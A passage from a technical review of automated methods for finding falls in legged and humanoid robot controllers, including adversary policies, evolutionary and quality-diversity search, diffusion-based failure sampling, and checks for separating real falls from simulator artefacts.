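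Grouping falls by the limit the robot crossed needs no new measurement, because the fall test already records that limit, but it puts very different trips in one group. Grouping them by motion comes closest to what an engineer would repair. It also takes the most judgement, because comparing every joint angle would separate two falls that differ only in how the arms swing. Treating mirror-image falls as the same seems unwise unless the controller is symmetric by design, because Shi and colleagues' controller learned to resist pushes on one side only.

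### Why one adversary learns one attack

PPO usually draws each force from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the adversary's network. Suppose a 100 N push to either side would topple the robot at a given moment, and the mean starts at zero. If the first few falls happen to follow pushes to the left, PPO moves the mean left, and later batches contain fewer and fewer pushes to the right. A single Gaussian can't represent "left or right, but nothing in between", because centering it between the two pushes would make zero force the most likely value. Once the robot falls in every trial, the reward provides no incentive to try other pushes.

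Shi and colleagues saw this tendency in their own runs and suggest either training several adversaries from different random seeds or changing the reward weights. The designer can't control which attacks emerge from different seeds, so they tried changing the weights. This produced a fall, a self-collision and an overloaded knee motor from the same method.

Those are three failure modes if we count by kind of violation, but only one of them is a fall. To get different falls from this method, the designer would need rewards that distinguish between them, such as a bonus when the robot lands on its right side. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every weakness.

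The number of seeds needed depends on how evenly the runs spread across the attacks. If each run ends in one of three equally likely attacks, finding all three takes 5.5 runs on average. Finding an attack that only 5% of runs reach takes 20 runs on average. That is 2.4 million trials at the 118,000 per run assumed in the previous section, or about 100 minutes on the parallel simulator. The Good–Turing estimate can help decide roughly when to stop. It estimates the chance that the next run will find a new attack by dividing the number of attacks seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 20 runs have found three attacks, one of them only once, that chance is about 5%.

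### Restarts and batches for the other families

The cross-entropy method and CMA-ES keep finding the same fall for much the same reason as the adversary. The remedies are to restart the search from different centres or to use several Gaussians at once.

Gradient ascent normally stops at the nearest peak, so it needs restarts to find different falls. Restarts help only if the starting points differ in how they affect the robot's motion. Random force sequences look very different from one another, but the forces within each one mostly cancel, so nearly all of them start the search close to no net push. It would be better to start from steady pushes in several directions and at several phases of the stride.

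Bayesian optimization explores because its acquisition rule favours pushes with uncertain outcomes. But 200 trials cover four parameters sparsely, since a grid of that size would have fewer than four values of each. The predicted score is also highest around a known fall, so the search tends to return there. Capping the score at the fall threshold removes the reward for making a known fall worse.

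Choosing trials in batches can spread them further. The formula for the surrogate model's variance uses the positions of the trials but not their scores. After choosing the first push of a batch, the algorithm can therefore lower the variance around that push before running it, which steers the second push elsewhere. If the first push turns out to be harmless, the batch still contains pushes from other regions.

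### Sampling falls in proportion to how often they occur

A different approach is to give up the search for a maximum and draw samples from all the disturbances that cause falls. If $p_0(x)$ describes how often each disturbance occurs, the target is

$$p^{*}(x) \propto \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ causes a fall}\}\;p_0(x)$$

which is also the ideal sampling density for estimating the probability of a fall. RADIUM's noisy gradient steps are one way to draw such samples.

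*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to reverse the step-by-step addition of noise to its training examples and can then turn pure noise into new examples. The network also takes the desired closeness to failure as an input. The method starts with disturbances drawn from $p_0$, sets a threshold that the half closest to failure reach, and trains on that half. It then uses the network to generate disturbances between that threshold and actual failure, simulates them, tightens the threshold and trains again. Unlike the cross-entropy method, it keeps useful samples from earlier rounds. A diffusion model can also represent several separate groups of disturbances, which a single Gaussian can't.

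Delecki and colleagues compared this method with a two-Gaussian version of the cross-entropy method and an adversary trained with PPO. All three used the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. To measure variety, they collected 1,000 reference failures by random testing and drew a neighbourhood around each, reaching to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Coverage is the share of those neighbourhoods that contain at least one of a method's 1,000 samples.

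The test closest to a legged robot is an upside-down pendulum that can fall left or right. Both older methods had coverage below 50% on it, so adding a second Gaussian did not reliably find both sides. They also stayed below 50% on a simulated lunar lander, where each disturbance has 400 numbers, as many as the humanoid's force sequence. The largest problem was an F-16's system for avoiding the ground, with 1,200 numbers:

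| Method | Samples that cause a failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy method, two Gaussians | 42% | 34% |
| PPO adversary | 41% | 0.2% |

The adversary's coverage, averaged over five runs, is so low that no run can have covered more than 1%. But Delecki and colleagues found no separate groups among the F-16 disturbances, so the adversary's low coverage there means that it kept repeating a small part of one broad group. Coverage therefore measures how well the samples spread, not how many failure modes they include.

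*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found a similar distortion in driving scenarios. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method sampled too few failures from two outlying groups and too many from a rare group between them. That was also the only scenario where its samples caused failures more often than the diffusion model's did. A search can therefore look efficient because it has narrowed to the failures that are easiest to reproduce.

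These methods are hard to use on a humanoid for two reasons. Nobody has good data for $p_0$, and treating every push within the disturbance limit as equally likely makes the mix of falls depend on where the designer set the limit. The methods also sample falls in proportion to their probability, so if one fall in a thousand is backward, 1,000 samples will contain about one backward fall. Measuring coverage is even harder because it requires a set of reference failures. To get these for the lander, Delecki and colleagues ran two billion random trials, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

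### Keeping the best push in each cell of a grid

Quality-diversity algorithms reserve as much space for rare failures as for common ones. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The designer chooses a few features of a trial and divides their ranges to form a grid of cells, called an archive, which holds at most one push per cell. For the humanoid, eight directions of fall, two supporting feet and five phases of the stride would make 80 cells.

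The algorithm fills it as follows:

1. It simulates a set of random pushes and places each in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a slightly altered copy of the push stored there.
3. It simulates the copy and finds the cell that matches the new trial.
4. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy has a higher search score than the push already there, and returns to step 2.

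The third step is needed because nobody can tell in advance which cell a push will land in. A push meant to improve on a fall to the left may instead cause a forward fall. It then competes only with other forward falls, so the best left fall can't displace it. The archive also keeps moderate pushes that an ordinary search would discard, such as one that forces a wide but safe step. A small change to one of these pushes may be enough to trip the robot.

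A filled cell does not always contain a fall, because the algorithm stores the best push it has found even if the robot stayed up. An empty cell doesn't mean that the robot is safe there, since Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty either because no solution belongs in it or because the search failed to find one. The designer can make the archive more useful through the choice of score, for instance by ranking every fall above every recovery and then preferring falls from weaker pushes. Each cell that contains a fall would then show the weakest push known to cause that kind of fall.

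Copying stored solutions at random takes many trials, so later versions of MAP-Elites use CMA-ES to fill the archive. *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (Cully, 2021) runs several of these searches, called emitters, side by side, and each restarts from another stored solution when it stops making progress. For trials that take a lot of time or computation, Cully points to SAIL, which uses a surrogate model to filter out unpromising candidates. Like other methods that use surrogate models, SAIL has difficulty when there are many parameters or when the score changes sharply between similar candidates.

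An emitter that ranks pushes by how much they improve the archive has a weakness of its own. As soon as it stores a good push, similar pushes bring almost no improvement, so it leaves a promising region too early. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, solved this with an algorithm called CMA-MAE, which gives each cell a threshold $t$ that rises gradually. A push with score $f$ earns $f - t$, and if that is positive, the threshold becomes

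$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f$$

Suppose five pushes in a row land in the same cell and each tips the robot to 80°, with the threshold starting at zero. If $\alpha$ is 1, the pushes score 80, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the emitter moves away at once. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, they score 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5, so the emitter has time to look for a harder fall nearby. If $\alpha$ is 0, the threshold never rises, and the algorithm behaves like CMA-ES with restarts from the archive. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used 0.01 in their main experiments.

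The rising threshold also helps when every push gets the same score, which leaves ordinary CMA-ES with no way to rank them. In CMA-MAE, each visit raises a cell's threshold, so pushes that land in less-visited cells rank higher and the search spreads across the archive.

### Nine hundred terrains for Cassie

*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, by Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues, makes the fullest use of this method on legged robots, searching over ground shapes rather than pushes. Each terrain consists of eight overlapping bumps or hollows. Eight numbers set the position, width, steepness, rotation and height of each one, so a terrain has 64 parameters. A simulated Cassie robot had to cross 16 m of this ground at 0.75 m/s.

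Six features, called descriptors, defined each cell of the archive. Five of them each recorded one penalty's share of the total, in steps of a tenth. The penalties were for errors in forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, for hard foot contacts and for stumbles. The sixth descriptor recorded whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground. CMA-MAE ran 10 emitters that each proposed 20 terrains per iteration, and the robot attempted every terrain 20 times from slightly different starts. That makes 4,000 attempts per iteration and 4 million over the full run of 1,000 iterations, which took eight hours on two graphics cards.

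The repeated attempts were necessary because a tiny change in the starting pose could lead to a different failure on the same terrain. The score therefore penalized inconsistency:

$$f = \sum_j \mathrm{mean}(\text{pen}_j) - \sum_j \mathrm{std}(\text{pen}_j) - 2u$$

The sums run over the five penalties, and $u$ is the share of attempts without a pelvis collision, or zero if no attempt had a collision. A terrain where the robot fell in one attempt out of 20 lost 1.9 points, a large deduction given that the archive's average score was about 4.7. In a run without the standard-deviation term, outcomes on the stored terrains varied much more.

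The search found 930 terrains for Cassie, 598 with a pelvis collision and 332 without. On one, the robot dropped from a high platform and landed badly. On another, it kept veering to one side along a narrow platform, but only at a particular platform width, which someone making test terrains by hand could easily miss. A second search, on the four-legged ANYmal, found 1,129 terrains. On one, the robot straddled an obstacle and kept hitting it with a hind leg.

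The count of 930 terrains overstates the number of distinct failure modes. A third of the terrains involve no pelvis collision, and two neighbouring cells may differ only in whether stumbles make up 39% or 41% of the penalty. The grid has 200,000 cells, but a terrain could occupy only about 3,500 of them because the five shares of the penalty must add up to one. If the shares were divided into steps of a fifth instead of a tenth, the same search on the same robot could have reported at most 250 terrains.

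Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then retrained the controllers in three ways, each for the same number of simulated steps. One version trained only on hand-made terrain. Another trained on half hand-made terrain and half terrain from the archive. The third trained on half hand-made terrain and half "hard random" terrain, in which every bump had its greatest height or depth. The table shows how often the robot finished without hitting its body on the ground. The archive terrains in the test had not been used in the retraining.

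| Retrained on | Cassie, hard random | Cassie, archive | ANYmal, hard random | ANYmal, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made terrain only | 92.8% | 74.3% | 86.5% | 59.8% |
| Half hard random | 98.2% | 87.6% | 95.4% | 87.6% |
| Half archive | 99.0% | 95.7% | 97.6% | 91.4% |

All the versions succeeded at least 97% of the time on hand-made terrain. The archive tests favour the controllers in the last row, which had trained on similar ground. The hard random tests are more convincing, because they favour the controllers in the middle row, yet the archive-trained controllers failed about half as often. But the results don't show that variety caused the improvement. The right comparison would have been a controller retrained on 750 equally difficult terrains that were similar to one another.

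The search was not compared with trained adversaries, Bayesian optimization, gradient-based methods or plain CMA-ES, so its results don't show that an archive finds more kinds of fall than those methods do. Some of its terrains are unrealistic, and others may be impossible for the robot to cross with any controller.

### What the designer forgot to measure

An archive ensures variety only in the features its designer chose to measure. Mouret and Clune acknowledge this, describing the stored solutions as diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space". If the only feature were the limit crossed, an archive would keep just two of the six falls above.

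The best test of this objection is a study of a robot arm, *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020). The arm infers which bottle a user wants from noisy joystick movements and helps the user reach it. The search chose the positions of the bottles and five errors in the user's path, and its score was the time the arm took, up to 10 s. Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran MAP-Elites, CMA-ES with restarts and random sampling for 10,000 trials each and repeated this five times. The table gives the average share of cells each method filled in two archives when there were two bottles. Both archives used the distance between the bottles as one feature.

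| Second feature | MAP-Elites | CMA-ES | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rational the user's movements appear | 62.8% | 24.8% | 22.3% |
| How far the user strays from a straight path | 63.0% | 38.9% | 48.4% |

CMA-ES narrowly beat random sampling on the first archive and clearly lost to it on the second, although the robot and the scenario parameters were the same. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a ranking of search methods. MAP-Elites did best on both archives, but it was the only method designed to fill their cells.

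In the most interesting failure, one bottle stood directly behind the other, and the arm stopped at the nearer one even though the user was steering almost perfectly towards the farther one. Neither feature measured whether the bottles were in line. The search found the failure because the archive had cells for nearly perfect users, where clumsy steering couldn't explain a high score. An archive can therefore reveal causes that its designer didn't choose as features, as it also did with Cassie's veering on the narrow platform.

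The objection still applies to the falls that the archive discards, because when two unrelated failures land in the same cell, the algorithm keeps only the one with the higher score. Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend examining the first failures, using them to define new features and searching again. A first step that takes less computation is to save every fall from the search, including those the archive rejected, and sort them again by a feature that the search never used. This needs no new trials if the simulator has recorded the robot's motion. The same check works on falls from a trained adversary or CMA-ES, so it would also be a fairer way to compare the families than counting the cells of one method's own archive.

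## Whether the falls found are real or artefacts of the simulator

Sorting falls into groups doesn't show whether any of them would happen outside the simulator. A search takes its score from the simulated robot, so it climbs errors in the simulation as readily as weaknesses in the controller. If $J_{\text{real}}(x)$ is the tilt that a push $x$ would cause on the real robot and $e(x)$ is the simulator's error, the search maximizes

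$$J_{\text{sim}}(x) = J_{\text{real}}(x) + e(x)$$

Even if the simulator's error averages zero, picking the push with the highest simulated tilt favours pushes whose tilt is overestimated. For example, suppose the real tilt and the error are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 10° and 5° across pushes. The highest simulated tilt in 1,000 random pushes is then about 36° above average, and about 7° of that is error. A software bug can do more harm because it is rare and large. If one push in 10,000 triggers a bug that makes the robot fall, a random test of 1,000 pushes has only about a 10% chance of triggering it. A random test of a million pushes would trigger it about 100 times, and a search that favours high simulated tilt would then try more pushes like those.

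### Errors that searches have exploited

Researchers who evolve simulated creatures have known for decades that searches can exploit simulator errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes, several of them about locomotion. Those searches rewarded movement rather than falls, but an error that wrongly adds energy to the simulation can produce either.

Karl Sims evolved simulated block-shaped creatures in the 1990s, at first using the Euler method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant within each time step. Some of his swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which added energy through numerical error and let them move impossibly fast. For a part that swings at $\omega$ radians per second, the method multiplies the energy by $1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2$ at every step of length $\Delta t$. With $\omega = 20$ and a step of 0.005 s, the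 energy grows by 1% per step and sevenfold in a second. Halving the step reduces the growth over a second to a factor of 2.7. Current robot simulators mostly use better methods, but stiff contacts can still cause smaller errors of the same kind.

Foot penetration also depends on the time step. In a later project on soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the lowest ones sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed them back up, and the robots vibrated their way across the floor. The researchers fixed this by adding damping at the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing the rule for the time step.

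In a simulator with a time step of 0.005 s, a humanoid's foot that comes down at 1 m/s can sink 5 mm into the floor in one time step. If the floor is modelled as a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, it then pushes back with 500 N and stores 1.25 J, although a 1 kg foot brought only 0.5 J. A search could find pushes that make the foot land at a point in the time step where the floor returns this extra energy to the leg.

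Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when they touched the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. A humanoid makes the same kind of contact between its own parts when its swinging foot hits its other ankle. A contact solver can also fail and return "not a number". Less-than and greater-than comparisons with this value are always false, so a fall test written as "height below 0.30 m" records no fall, while one written as "not above 0.30 m" records one.

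Search algorithms can still exploit bugs in the simulator. University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student project in which the best evolved robot used a physics bug to fly away. The fitness values looked fine, and the student noticed the problem only after making a video.

These anecdotes don't cover friction, but the way simulators model it suggests that it could produce artificial falls. Real friction resists sliding about equally in every horizontal direction, so its limit can be drawn as a circle. Some simulators use a square inside that circle instead, which is easier to compute but gives 29% less grip midway between its corners. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a 33 kg robot would then slip at 194 N when pushed towards a corner, but at 137 N when pushed 45° away from it. A search over push directions could report the slip at 137 N as a weakness of the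 controller.

An inaccurate motor model can hide real falls or produce false ones. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) lists effects that simplified models leave out, such as friction that varies with joint speed, lag in the gears and torque that ripples as the motor turns. A simulated motor with no torque limit tends to hide falls, because the leg is always strong enough for a recovery step. A simulated motor that is too weak produces falls that the real robot would avoid. Such a fault can be hard to notice. In a 1996 experiment described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a bug disabled a simulated robot arm's main motor, but the arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round. The researchers noticed the bug only because evolution took five times as long as before.

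Forces that switch at the control rate can be implausible even if the simulator's physics is right. An adversary without a smoothness penalty can reverse its full force up to 50 times a second, which no passer-by could do. It also changes the force at the moment the controller reads its sensors, so the effect first appears in the readings 0.02 s later. A real push can start at any time between readings, so the delay averages 0.01 s.

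### How exposed each family is

The available measurements come mostly from tasks other than finding falls, so any ranking of the four families is partly inference.

Adversary policies look the most exposed to simulator errors. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It studied neural networks that replace a physics simulator by predicting the next state of an ANYmal D quadruped. Walking controllers trained in three of these networks earned simulated rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a controller trained in the original developers' network. In a separate physics simulator, the three controllers fell in every episode, while the other fell in 10%. Training had moved the three into states far from the networks' data, where prediction errors raised their reward.

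An adversary trained to cause falls would presumably exploit simulator errors too, since reinforcement learning would reward it for doing so. Because the adversary also reacts to the robot's state, it can steer the robot back to the same simulator quirk from many starting poses, which makes an artefact look like a consistent weakness in the robot.

For population methods, the anecdotes show that long searches do find bugs, but not how often, because researchers write up the surprising cases. Some population methods may also avoid bugs that depend on precise parameter values. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, studied an evolution strategy that maximizes the average reward of a Gaussian cloud of fixed width. In one test, the reward rose along a path that grew steadily narrower. With a wide cloud, the strategy stopped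 early, because further along too many of its samples would have missed the path, while a method that followed the slope reached the end. In a simulated humanoid, controllers trained with the evolution strategy kept more of their performance under random changes to their weights than those trained with a genetic algorithm or a policy gradient method.

Applied to pushes, this averaging would favour a broad weakness over a simulator quirk that needs exact timing. But Lehman and colleagues kept the width of the sampling distribution fixed and left open what happens when it adapts. CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method can both narrow their distributions around a quirk, and how readily they do so depends on how many samples guide each update.

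If only pushes that land within a particular millisecond trigger a simulator quirk, and the search samples push times from a normal distribution centred there with a standard deviation of 0.1 s, about 16 pushes in a batch of 4,096 will trigger it. A cross-entropy search that keeps the best 1% has 41 elites, so these pushes can make up 16 of them and sharply narrow the next batch. CMA-ES, with its default weights, gives the top 16 pushes less than 5% of the total weight, so the broader pattern among the samples still determines where the centre moves.

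Another test by Lehman and colleagues had a hole of zero reward at the top of a hill. The wide search distribution settled with its centre in the hole, because most of its samples landed on the high ground around it. The centre of the final distribution may therefore be a push that doesn't make the robot fall, so an engineer should replay pushes that the search simulated instead.

Claims about the other two families, gradient searches and Bayesian optimization, rest only on inference. Gradient searches can follow even a narrow path to a simulator error that grows smoothly, such as the Euler method's energy gain, but they have no slope to follow toward a collision bug that appears suddenly. They are also affected by any softening of contact that the simulator uses to make its gradients useful. Bayesian optimization often runs too few trials to find rare bugs. For example, if a bug affects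 0.1% of the allowed pushes, 200 random trials have an 18% chance of hitting it. Those trials would miss an equally narrow real weakness just as often, so encountering fewer bugs is no reason to prefer Bayesian optimization.

### An attack replayed on a real ANYmal

Shi and colleagues provide direct evidence that a simulated attack can carry over to hardware. They attacked the competition controller through false orientation readings and walking commands. The attack destabilized both the simulated and the real robot at 3° of orientation error, but neither at 2°. They stopped the hardware runs before the robot hit the ground, so they observed a loss of balance, not a completed fall.

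The agreement at both settings is more convincing than one successful attack would be, because a simulator that greatly exaggerated the robot's weakness would probably have shown falls at 2° as well. The size of the error is also realistic. Motion capture showed that the robot's orientation estimate was wrong by almost 3° at worst on a flat indoor floor. After retraining, the controller withstood new attacks with errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and on the robot.

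They did not replay external forces on hardware because they could not reproduce them accurately, so the most common disturbance remains untested there. False readings and commands enter through the controller's inputs, which work the same way on the robot as in the simulator. A push acts through the body, joints and feet, where the simulator's approximations matter more. The result is good evidence that falls caused by sensor attacks are real for one robot on flat ground, but weaker evidence that a push found by search would topple it.

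### Simulators fitted to data

One remedy for artefacts caused by simulator errors is to correct the simulator with data from the robot. Dao and Fern (2026) do this in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*. They sort all the values of a joint's angle recorded on the robot, do the same for the simulator, and measure the gaps between values of equal rank. They repeat this for joint speeds and commands, then use CMA-ES to adjust the simulator so that the total gap is small. They don't compare simulated and real motion moment by moment, because small differences at the start soon grow large.

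Less than five minutes of walking data was enough to correct the simulator for a four-legged Unitree Go2. With a spring tied to one leg, the robot drifted by more than 2 m in some tests under its original controller and failed outright at walking to one side. After the controller was retrained in the corrected simulator, the robot's worst drift was about 0.4 m.

The method failed on the Digit humanoid. The robot fell backward whenever it was told to walk backward, but the fitted simulator never reproduced these falls. The recordings contained no successful backward walking that could show where the simulator and the robot began to differ. According to Dao and Fern, adding the falls to the data would not have helped, because the optimizer can match a fall with any change that makes the simulated robot collapse, however unphysical. Falls are also chaotic, and the controller's commands become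 erratic in states that were rare in training. It seems safer to fit the simulator to walking and successful recoveries, and leave out data recorded after the robot has lost its balance.

A simulator can also miss real falls, such as Digit's backward fall, which never happens in simulation. Filtering the search results can remove false falls, but it can't add the missed ones.

Learned simulators can have this problem in an extreme form. Singh started from a recording of 200 s of walking without a fall. In networks trained on it, controllers fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes, while the same controllers fell in all 80 episodes in the physics simulator. A search run inside such a network would find almost no falls. Training on 6 million steps of broader data led to too many falls instead. The robot's original controller fell in 15.5% of the network's episodes, compared with 1 of 80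 in the physics simulator.

Singh traces part of this second failure to mistakes in training the networks. The physics simulator was also hand-built, and no test involved a real robot, so the figures apply only to these particular networks. The results for 18 slightly retrained copies of the original network are a more general warning. All of them predicted the physics simulator's motion better than the original did, one step and eight steps ahead, yet controllers trained in 13 of them failed. Taking a controller already known to walk, running it in each network and measuring how well it followed commands was a better guide to these failures than the eight-step error. An engineer can run the same check before a search, because falls counted in a simulator where a proven controller can't walk are unreliable.

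### Replay checks in order of cost

The table sets out checks for a single fall, cheapest first. The numbers of trials are suggestions.

| Check | Trials per fall | Artefacts it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the starting state | 20 | Contacts that depend on exact timing |
| Half the time step | 20, each taking twice the computation | Foot penetration and energy gains |
| Different contact settings | 540 (27 settings, 20 starts each) | Falls that need a particular friction or stiffness |
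| A second simulator | 20, after building a second robot model | Bugs and approximations found in one simulator only |
| The real robot | A few | Errors that both simulators share |

For the first check, the engineer can change each joint angle by up to half a degree and shift the push by up to 0.01 s. The score used in the search for difficult Cassie terrains included a similar check, a penalty for inconsistent outcomes.

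Halving the simulator's time step can change the controller by accident. In Dao and Fern's setup, the walking network acts 50 times a second, but the joint controller that turns its commands into torques runs once per simulator step. Halving the step would double the joint controller's rate, and that alone might keep the robot from falling. Holding each torque for two of the shorter steps keeps that controller at its original rate.

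Contact settings should stay within a plausible range. Singh chose the simulator's friction, contact timing, joint inertia and joint damping by comparing 108 combinations with recorded walking. An engineer could keep every combination that fits the recording nearly as well as the best one, and replay the fall with each.

Randomizing a simulator's parameters cannot produce an effect that is missing from its equations, which is Cha and colleagues' main objection to the method. For example, no combination of simulated joint friction and inertia could imitate the spring on the Go2's leg, and controllers retrained on the fitted values did far worse than before. Cha and colleagues instead use a small neural network with random weights to add a limited torque to each joint, depending on the robot's state. They draw new weights for every training episode to make controllers more robust. The same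 random networks could test whether a fall still happens under motor errors that nobody has modelled.

The evidence for checking failures in a second simulator comes from autonomous driving. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings. They used MAP-Elites to generate difficult roads separately in each simulator, then ran each simulator's roads in the other. They reported a failure only where the two agreed. These joint results were better than either sibling's alone at predicting failures in a third simulator, which replicates a particular 1:16 scale electric car.

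The replica was itself a simulation, so the study doesn't show that agreement predicts failures of a physical car. The driving networks could also get extra training for each simulator, whereas a controller under test has to stay fixed. And two simulators can agree because they share an error. If both model the floor as perfectly rigid, a fall that depends on that rigidity can appear in both. Before the replay, the controller should walk undisturbed in the second simulator about as well as in the first.

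Hardware tests of pushes need a force that engineers can measure and repeat. A 5 kg sandbag that swings down from a height of 0.8 m has a momentum of about 20 N·s when it hits the robot. If the bag stops on contact, it transfers all of that momentum, which is equivalent to a push of 100 N for 0.2 s. With the robot in a loose harness, engineers can start from a lower height and work up. A sandbag can reproduce a single push, but not a sequence of 400 forces.

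### Fixed and reactive replay of an adversary

An engineer can replay a fall found by an adversary policy in two ways. In a fixed replay, the engineer applies the forces recorded in the original trial at the same times. In a reactive replay, the adversary policy keeps running and chooses new forces as it observes the robot.

A fixed replay tests the original force sequence, but it can miss a real weakness. If the stride shifts, for example on a floor of different stiffness, the recorded pushes no longer arrive at the same points in the stride. Singh measured how quickly this kind of mismatch builds up by replaying recorded joint commands in the physics simulator. The simulated motion matched the recording well for about half a second, but after 2 s it was further off than a forecast that the robot would hold its starting pose. A fixed force replay should drift more slowly, because the walking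 controller still corrects the robot's motion, but 4 s is plenty of time for the stride to shift.

A reactive replay corrects the timing, but the adversary may then cause a different fall, or exploit a quirk of the new simulator. The two results are therefore most useful together:

| Fixed replay | Reactive replay | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot falls | Robot falls | The original forces still work, so the weakness is probably real |
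| Robot stays up | Robot falls | The timing has shifted, or the adversary has found another fall |
| Robot falls | Robot stays up | The fall holds, but the adversary relies on details of the first simulator |
| Robot stays up | Robot stays up | An artefact, or a real fall that depends on small details |

In the second case, comparing the robot's motion with the original trial shows whether the fall is the same. The fixed replay is enough for searches that set the whole disturbance in advance.

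On hardware, a fixed replay of false readings or commands needs only a file of recorded values. In a reactive replay, the adversary has to run on the robot, so its inputs must be things the robot can measure. An adversary trained with the simulator's exact velocity as an input would have to use an estimate instead. Engineers who plan a reactive hardware test should therefore restrict the adversary's inputs to what the robot can measure from the start, even if that makes falls harder to find in simulation.

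### Real falls that depend on small details

Strict checks also reject real falls. A robot may trip because its toe is 2 mm too low to clear the edge of a step, and a slightly different starting pose or floor stiffness would prevent the fall. If each of the four simulated checks accepts 80% of real falls, independently of the others, only 41% pass all four.

An odd-looking result can also be correct. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment in which evolved programs solved a logic problem with what seemed like too few rules. The experimenters suspected a bug, but the programs passed a test of every possible case. They relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules.

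An engineer can search near the original push in the altered simulator instead of repeating only that push, because a toe that catches a step at 150 N in one simulator may need 154 N in another. The search could try 100 pushes within 10% of the original size and 0.05 s of its timing. If some of them cause the same trip, the weakness is still there, at a slightly different push. If the fall came from the simulated ground kicking out a sunken foot, halving the time step should weaken the kick for all these pushes, because a foot that sinks half as far stores a quarter of the energy.

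Energy accounts offer another way to tell a delicate fall from an impossible one, and they need no new trials if the simulator has logged forces and speeds. Apart from a little energy stored in soft contacts, a fixed floor can only take energy out of the robot. The change in the robot's mechanical energy should therefore satisfy

$$\Delta E \le W_{\text{push}} + W_{\text{motors}}$$

where $W_{\text{push}}$ and $W_{\text{motors}}$ are the work done by the push and by the joint motors. A 100 N push that lasts 0.2 s does 10 J of work if the trunk moves with it at 0.5 m/s. If the robot gains 40 J while the motors add only 5 J, the simulator has created the rest, and the engineer can discard the fall however often it repeats. A trip by 2 mm passes this test. So does a fall caused by wrong friction or a motor that is too weak, which is why the account can't replace the other checks.

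Falls that pass the energy test but recur in only some of the replays belong on a separate list, with the share of replays in which the robot fell. Even a low share can matter in use. If a robot receives a particular shove once a day and falls one time in 20, it will fall about every three weeks.
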